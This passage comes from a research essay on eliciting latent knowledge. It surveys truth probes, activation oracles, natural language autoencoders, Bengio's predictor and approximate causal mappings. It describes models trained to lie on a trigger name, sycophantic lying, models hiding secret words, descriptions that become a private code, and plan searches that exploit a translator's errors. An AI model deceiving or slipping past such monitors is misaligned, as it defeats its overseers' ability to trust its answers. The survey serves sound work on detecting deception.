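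*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes in a case closer to the vault. The researchers trained language models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The probes still recovered the right answers to a significant extent, even though the models were giving wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the models still needed the right answers for Alice's prompts, so they were more likely to keep a readable representation of the truth than other models might be.

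Studies from 2025 reached conflicting conclusions about whether probes transfer to new subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they generally fail, although probes trained on any one of three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on the other two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, on a broad set of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

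Ying, Ravfogel and their co-authors found a pattern that explains some of the conflict. Most of these studies measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. In Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

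- In sycophantic lying, the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so that a *true* statement breaks the user's expectations and counts as the lie.

In ordinary data, saying what is true coincides with saying what the user expects, as a fever coincides with a high thermometer reading. The inverted prompts separate the two, and a probe trained on those prompts scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance.

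A probe trained on all the sets at once did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general direction for truth exists. This is less reassuring for the owner, because a probe that succeeds on every set, including the inverted one where true statements count as lies, can't simply be tracking whether statements are true. Training it also required examples of each kind of lie, and the owner has no examples of a deception that nobody has thought of. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the general direction, its answers got slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction to decide what to say.

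Two other results show that a good score on familiar cases can easily mislead. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes read from the fourth layer of a model were nearly perfect on plain statements but scored about 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" in it, because they labeled true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a program that sees only the wording of each sentence. After training on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, the program got every "smaller than" sentence wrong. On those sentences, the published probes were right about 7 percent of the time for one model and 55 percent for a larger one, so the smaller model's probe had probably learned little more than a similar pattern in the wording.

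*Rift* (2026) describes a probe for detecting lies that scored a perfect 1.0 when transferred between geography, science and history, but the test used only 12 facts from each subject and one small model.

Removing known correlates helps somewhat. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answers to trivia questions and trained probes to judge whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so its length or style alone gave no clue. The table compares these "balanced" probes with the usual kind, which predict directly whether an answer is correct. Both kinds were trained only on TriviaQA questions, and each cell gives the balanced probe's AUROC first.

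| Model | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The usual probes did better on familiar questions for two of the three models, but the balanced probes did better in five of the six new tests. This is what one would expect if the usual probes relied partly on clues specific to TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of probe also read the model's activity at different words, so the comparison isn't clean. A score of 0.57 or even 0.74 is also far too low to rely on for guarding a diamond. The method can remove only correlates that depend on the wording of the question and answer. It would not correct an error that the model shares with the people who wrote the answer key.

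### Models that read other models

A probe answers one question, but researchers have also trained language models to answer any question about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in many the task was to predict the words before or after the point where the activity was recorded.

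They then tested the readers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The reader named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. This is real transfer, because the word did not appear in the text and the reader had never been given activity from a model with a secret before.

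Later tests were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the readers often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but made-up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the nearby text from the activity and uses it to answer. Such a reader resembles the indirect map c\*, with text in place of footage. It is right whenever the answer can be inferred from the text, but it is no use for finding information in the model that the text doesn't show.

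To discourage this, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote training questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. Together with other changes, this raised the reader's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is guessing. Their readers still made things up frequently. In the secret-word test, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When the same question was asked ten times and at least eight answers had to agree, the reader answered only 19 percent of the questions but was right on 94 percent of those. An owner might accept fewer answers in exchange for that accuracy, though agreement would not protect against a mistake the reader makes every time.

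Another design is trained mostly without an answer key. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one network describes a model's activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether a good reconstruction requires an accurate description by starting the describing network on entirely implausible statements. After training, the pair reconstructed the activity almost as well as pairs that had started from plausible statements, yet 99.3 percent of the statements were still implausible. The English sentences had in effect become a private code between the two networks, which shows that a description can carry the information needed for reconstruction without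 meaning what it appears to mean.

### Predictors built from human statements

All these methods start with a network that has its own ontology and then try to translate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes building a predictor whose variables are human statements from the beginning. Each variable is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and the predictor estimates the probability that it is true given the training data.

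The design depends on a program that separates facts from reports in the data before training. Proven theorems and direct measurements appear as plain statements, while nearly everything else appears in the form "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault". To explain a report, the predictor has to evaluate several possibilities, including that the claim is true and that the guard was lying. The owner can then ask about the diamond itself instead of what someone would say about it. In effect, the design replaces the map c with a shared vocabulary.

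The approach then depends on whether the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" means the same thing inside the predictor as it does to the owner. Bengio and colleagues assume that it does, and give an argument for this. They argue that the same sentence has to help explain measurements, paraphrases, translations and the reports of many people. A variable with a different meaning might fit a few of these records but would generally fit the whole collection less well, and the predictor would need extra complexity to make up for it. They also argue that facts explain reports better than other reports do, because facts are usually among the causes of people's beliefs.

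This is a better argument than any based on labels alone, because it ties each sentence to many kinds of evidence. It works best against arbitrary deviant meanings, while close correlates of the truth are harder to exclude. Suppose the predictor used "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "careful people who checked would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". That meaning would explain the reports at least as well as the truth does, and would behave the same way under paraphrase and translation. The data would distinguish the two meanings only if they included measurements that contradicted what careful people believed.

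Critics made related objections to earlier versions of the plan. A commenter on *Bengio's alignment proposal* wrote that the idea still has to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge directly. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* expresses doubt that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, and argues that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because the same correlations fit many causal explanations. A reader of that essay replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes generally precede their effects, and that an AI could also learn from the causal language people use. This reply is somewhat persuasive for familiar situations, but people's causal language is least reliable in situations nobody has met before.

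Bengio concedes much of this. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the variables would drift, and suggested testing whether they match what an ordinary language model would say. Such a test would catch gross drift like that found in the autoencoders, but not a variable that tracked informed opinion, because an ordinary language model has learned mostly from what people wrote. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the predictor's network could contain beliefs that never surface as sentences. It therefore aims for a weaker property, that the predictor should rarely be confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. With enough data and computing power, an owner could then trust a confident "yes" and treat everything else as a reason not to act. But this too assumes that the sentence has kept its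 ordinary meaning.

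## The truth of answers given through an imperfect mapping

Even if a translator uses every word in its ordinary sense, its mapping will be approximate. It might count a crystal with a few missing atoms as a diamond, or a dented wall as a wall. Answers given through such a mapping can still be plainly true. *Reductionism* (2008), an essay on levels of description in physics, gives the example of a Boeing 747. A computer could model the aircraft perfectly using only elementary particles and forces, with nothing in its memory that stands for a wing. Someone could still work out the positions of the wings from the model, and would be right to say that the plane has wings, even if it is unclear exactly which atoms belong to them.

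Other answers do depend on such details. Whether an approximate mapping gives a true answer depends on how large its error is and how close the case is to a point where the answer would change.

### Measuring the error

With most mappings, predicting in the AI's model and then translating the result gives a slightly different answer from translating first and then predicting in the human model. This difference is a natural measure of the mapping's error, and Rosaler's condition for local reductions limits it. The intended answer is found by predicting first and translating last, but people go on reasoning from the answers they get. An owner who hears that the vault is locked will conclude, using the human model, that nobody can get in tonight. The owner has reached this conclusion by predicting from a translated answer, so the difference between the two routes measures how far such conclusions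 can go wrong.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define the error for interventions, or deliberate changes to a system. Their example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. The finer model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points, and the coarser one has a single variable for the wind pattern and another for the temperature pattern. Given some change in the wind, one can calculate the temperature everywhere and then classify the result, or classify the wind and predict the temperature pattern from that. If i′ is a change to the finer model and i is its counterpart in the coarser one, the gap between the two results is

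|c(F′(s′, i′)) − F(c(s′), i)|,

where the bars stand for any suitable measure of distance. Beckers and colleagues combine the gaps into a single number in several ways:

- the worst gap over all states and interventions
- the average gap over states, weighted by how probable they are, for the worst intervention
- the probability that the gap exceeds some limit, for people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones

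These numbers can differ greatly for the same mapping. As with natural latents, a mapping that fails only on the rare nights when a theft occurs can have a tiny average gap but a very large worst gap.

The worst case can also be too strict. In principle, someone could bring a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also allow an average over the ways a change is likely to come about. This is sensible for heaters but riskier for an AI's plans, because a search for the best plan may settle on a very unusual way of doing something.

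The measure of distance depends on what people care about. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, not which way it faces, so the distance between two states should ignore its orientation. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) similarly measures error only over the combinations of interventions and questions of interest. So a mapping that is useless for most purposes could still work very well for one question.

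The error also depends on background conditions. Methods that learn a mapping from data usually assume these conditions will stay the same. A mapping that worked under all conditions would be safer, but learning one would take data from infinitely many environments. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) describes a compromise, a method that looks for the mapping with the smallest error under the worst conditions within a chosen distance of the observed ones. Its mappings held up better than earlier ones when conditions shifted. To use this method, the owner of the vault would first have to decide how far from normal a theft might be.

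### How a small error becomes a false answer

Many yes-or-no questions depend on a quantity that varies by degree. Suppose each plan has a security score between 0 and 1 in the AI's model, a plan counts as secure if it scores above 0.5, and the translator reports the score to within 0.05. The translator can then be wrong only about plans that score between 0.45 and 0.55, which are 10 percent of all plans if the scores are spread evenly. The share it gets wrong will probably be smaller. If its errors are also spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, it gives the wrong answer for 2.5 percent of plans, and half of these are insecure plans that it calls secure.

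Those figures apply to plans chosen at random, but an AI searching for a good plan doesn't choose that way. Suppose it considers a thousand plans, that less secure plans are always cheaper, and that it picks the cheapest plan the translator classifies as secure. On average, the translator will wrongly classify 12 or 13 insecure plans as secure, all of them cheaper than any secure plan. The chance that there are no such plans is about three in a million, so the chosen plan is almost certain to be insecure, even though the translator classifies 97.5 percent of plans correctly.

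The owner can prevent this by accepting only plans with a reported score above 0.55, because the true score can't be more than 0.05 lower. This threshold rules out some good plans. It also works only if the 0.05 limit reliably holds for every plan, since a search can find the few plans with large errors even when the average error is tiny.

Errors also accumulate when a verdict combines many answers, such as whether the walls will hold, whether the guard is awake and whether the camera is working. If twenty answers are each independently 95 percent reliable, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For all twenty to be right 95 percent of the time, each would have to be about 99.7 percent reliable.

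If the answers are not independent, the chance that all twenty are right could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if all the mistakes happen on the same nights, and 0 if exactly one answer is wrong every night. Mistakes may be harder to notice in the first case, though, because the twenty wrong answers can agree with one another.

### A question with no exact counterpart

Sometimes no exact mapping exists. Suppose the owner has two vaults 1,000 km apart and asks whether their alarms went off at the same time. In special relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. If the alarms are simultaneous for one observer, they go off at slightly different times for a second observer who moves at speed v relative to the first along the line between the vaults. For ordinary speeds, the difference is v times the distance between the vaults, divided by the square of the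 speed of light, which is about 3 nanoseconds at 300 metres per second.

The everyday concept of "the same time" isn't relative to an observer, so nothing in relativity matches it exactly, and a very strict translator might refuse to answer. But people who ask this question usually mean something like "within a second", and in that sense the answer is "yes" for both observers. A satellite navigation engineer might need to be more careful, because light travels about a metre in 3 nanoseconds.

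Over much greater distances, the everyday concept stops being useful. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Two people who pass each other in the street at a relative speed of one metre per second, along the line to Andromeda, differ by about three days on what is happening there "now". A translator can therefore answer the question about the alarms, because all the reasonable substitutes for "the same time" agree as closely as the asker needs. They don't agree closely enough to answer a question about what happened in Andromeda this morning.

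### Four rules for answering

When the substitutes disagree, the translator needs a rule for what to say. For example, in 1763 the owner of the jade in the vault asks whether the jade will still be there after a plan that turns jadeite into nephrite. At least four readings of "the jade" fit everything the owner has said so far.

| What "the jade" means | Will it be there? |
|---|---|
| Stone with the hardness and colour by which people recognize jade | yes |
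| Stone of the same mineral as the samples the owner has seen | no |
| This lump, if a lump can survive a change of material | yes |
| This lump, if so large a change of material destroys it | no |

One rule is to answer from whichever mapping best fits how people use the word. Lewis's preference for the nearest near-realization works this way, and Schaffner's corrected theories similarly keep an old vocabulary while adjusting what it implies. For jade, the best fit is probably the first reading, so the answer is "yes". The owner gets a short, clear reply, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. If the second reading had fitted slightly better, the translator would have said "no" with the same confidence.

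A stricter rule counts a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable mapping, and as false only if it is false on every one. Philosophers call this supervaluation, and Kit Fine applied it to vague words in 1975. Since the four readings disagree, "the jade will be there" is neither true nor false. The translator can still say that there will be a hard stone in the vault, which is true on every reading. It can also say that the jade will either be there or not. Many people find it odd that this statement is true when neither half is true by itself.

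As with a patchwork of local mappings, the main drawback is that the translator gives no definite answers about unfamiliar plans. Someone also has to decide which mappings are acceptable. Including an eccentric mapping can only reduce the number of definite answers, but the translator can become overconfident if a reasonable one is left out.

The translator could instead report how close a statement is to being true. Philosophers of science have tried to define closeness to the truth since the 1960s, when Karl Popper wanted to explain how one false theory can be better than another. If the new stone has four of the five features people use to recognize jade, the translator might call the statement 80 percent true. But a dealer would give more weight to the price and might put the figure far lower. The owner could also mistake "80 percent" for the probability that nobody steals the stone.

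A deeper problem is that closeness to the truth can depend on vocabulary, as David Miller showed in the 1970s. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" seems closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still". But another language could describe the same kinds of weather with the basic words "hot", "Minnesotan" (both hot and rainy or neither) and "Arizonan" (both hot and windy or neither). In that language, the second forecast seems closer because it gets only "hot" wrong, while the first gets all three words wrong.

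| | Hot, rainy, windy? | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| "Cold, rainy and windy" | no, yes, yes (1 mistake) | no, no, no (3 mistakes) |
| "Cold, dry and still" | no, no, no (3 mistakes) | no, yes, yes (1 mistake) |

Lewis could reply that "rainy" is a more natural property than "Minnesotan". That reply is convincing for weather, but the variables in an AI's model might look as strange to us as "Minnesotan" does. It seems best to count an answer's mistakes using the asker's vocabulary, because the asker has to act on the answer.

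The last rule is to answer, but to add a warning if the answer varies between refinements of the asker's concept. A refinement is a more precise concept that agrees with the original in every case the asker has met. For jade, the translator might say, "Yes, but people use the word for two different minerals, and your stone will have changed from one to the other." Christiano considered a similar case where Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill. He thought it would be better for an AI to describe this situation than to choose between "sick" and "not sick".

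This rule can produce far too many warnings, because almost every concept has refinements that disagree somewhere. A question with twenty vague words, each with two refinements, has about a million possible readings. The translator has to leave out differences the asker wouldn't care about, and it may misjudge which those are.

For the vault, the most sensible policy is probably to say a plain "yes" only when every acceptable mapping gives that answer, and otherwise to give the best-fitting answer with a warning. With the warning, the owner would still get an answer about the jade but would also know there was more to ask.

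### What a faithful answer can leave out

A warning helps only when the missing information bears on some reading of the question. Christiano worried about information that the map c drops. In his example, an AI's plan involves building machines so tiny that the human model doesn't include them. Without the machines, people seem to be in charge of their affairs, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are steering the future. People who ask whether they are in control could get the wrong answer from a mapping that is faithful to the human model.

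Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem but later came to think, tentatively, that it was manageable. His main reason was that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand.

In the 1840s, for example, doctors went from post-mortem examinations to maternity wards without knowing about bacteria. If one of them had asked an AI, "Are my hands clean?", a faithful answer might have been "yes", because the doctor used "clean" to mean free of visible dirt. But the doctor could also have asked, "Will more mothers die if I go straight to the ward?" The AI would have used its knowledge of bacteria to predict the deaths and translated only the prediction into the doctor's terms, so it would have correctly answered "yes". Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that handwashing lowered death rates, well before most doctors accepted that germs cause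 disease.

The second question works because, to give the intended answer, the AI first predicts with a model that includes bacteria and then translates the prediction into terms that leave them out. A doctor who learns only that the hands are clean, and then predicts with a model that has no bacteria in it, will attribute the deaths to bad luck.

Christiano also argued that people don't have to understand everything at once. If they stay safe, can think clearly and keep their options open, they can learn about the tiny machines later and decide then what to do. The machines might interfere with their thinking, for example by slightly biasing events in the brain so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. These events would look random in the human model. But an AI that caused the bias, or could prevent it, would understand that the events favoured paperclips, and people can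 understand that fact too. If computers made of tiny machines did the planning, the AI would need either a general grasp of what those computers would do or a simulation of them. Either way, it would have knowledge that a translator could pass on.

This argument is strongest for deliberate harm, because an AI can hardly steer towards an outcome it doesn't represent at all. It is weaker for accidents, because an AI that looks only a few weeks ahead may know about the machines without knowing that they will cause a disaster in thirty years. People also have to ask about the right consequences, as the doctor did, and early enough to act on the answer. Christiano made the conclusion conditional on people otherwise remaining competitive with their AI.

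### Teaching the asker new concepts

People could extend the human model instead of fitting every answer into it. The owner of the jade would not have understood an explanation in terms of sodium and magnesium, but could have told the two minerals apart by density, which can be found by weighing a stone in air and then in water. Jadeite is about 3.3 times as dense as water and nephrite about 3.0 times. After practising on a few samples, the owner could have asked whether the *jadeite* would still be in the vault, and the answer would have been a clear "no".

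People probably won't need lessons of this kind for everything. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an advanced AI may keep recognizing dogs or chairs by much the same features as people do, because there may be no better way. Theoretical concepts are more likely to diverge, since even human physicists keep replacing theirs. Concepts invented for a special purpose, such as those of chess, are also more likely to diverge.

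Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent new words for such concepts, even though a long description could express any of them using existing words. They point out that we could also do without the word "house", but we would have to repeat its description every time and could not form words like "houseboat". In one experiment, they created a word for answers that a language model itself rates as good. When they asked for something extremely "good" in this sense, the model gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for something extremely "not good". One of the "not good" answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, which suggests that the model rates refusals poorly.

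*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a model can explain such words. The researchers added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the word on examples that paired requests containing it with one kind of answer, such as a single sentence or flattery. Then they asked Gemma what the word meant and tested the explanation by putting it in the request in place of the word.

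Over seven concepts, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour an average of 92 percent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. Gemma's longer explanations moved it 83 percent of the way, and the best single-word synonyms 39 percent. But an explanation that works on the model may not help a person. One synonym Gemma gave for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The word apparently suggests brevity to both models, but a person learning the concept from Gemma would not have guessed that.

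Testing the people who are supposed to learn is therefore better. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with the chess program's concepts. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that were stronger along its preferred line of play than along worse lines. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and measured whether that version then did better on new ones. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games explained them too well.

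Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. This is encouraging, but all four players received the lessons, so we can't tell whether they learned the concepts or learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less of a concern with players who already look for unobvious ideas. They also admit that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for one of the concepts had in common. The players may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into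 words. That would help them play chess but would not by itself let them ask a question about the idea. Because the researchers kept only teachable concepts, we can learn little from the results about the ones they discarded.

There is also evidence of learning outside the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes research from 2023 that found human Go players had improved since superhuman programs arrived, by moving away from traditional strategies. Language models could make such learning easier by adapting their explanations to each person. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that a model keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and help the user understand the model over several rounds of conversation. Such a model could also better guess which warnings an asker would want.

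However, a model that has learned what someone believes can also predict what that person will accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest answers. We should be cautious about lessons for the same reason, because a lesson is also behaviour that people reward when it seems right to them. Lessons are safest when the learner can check them independently. The owner of the jade can weigh the stones, and a grandmaster can play out the moves, but the owner of the vault can't easily check a new concept that applies only to plans nobody has tried.
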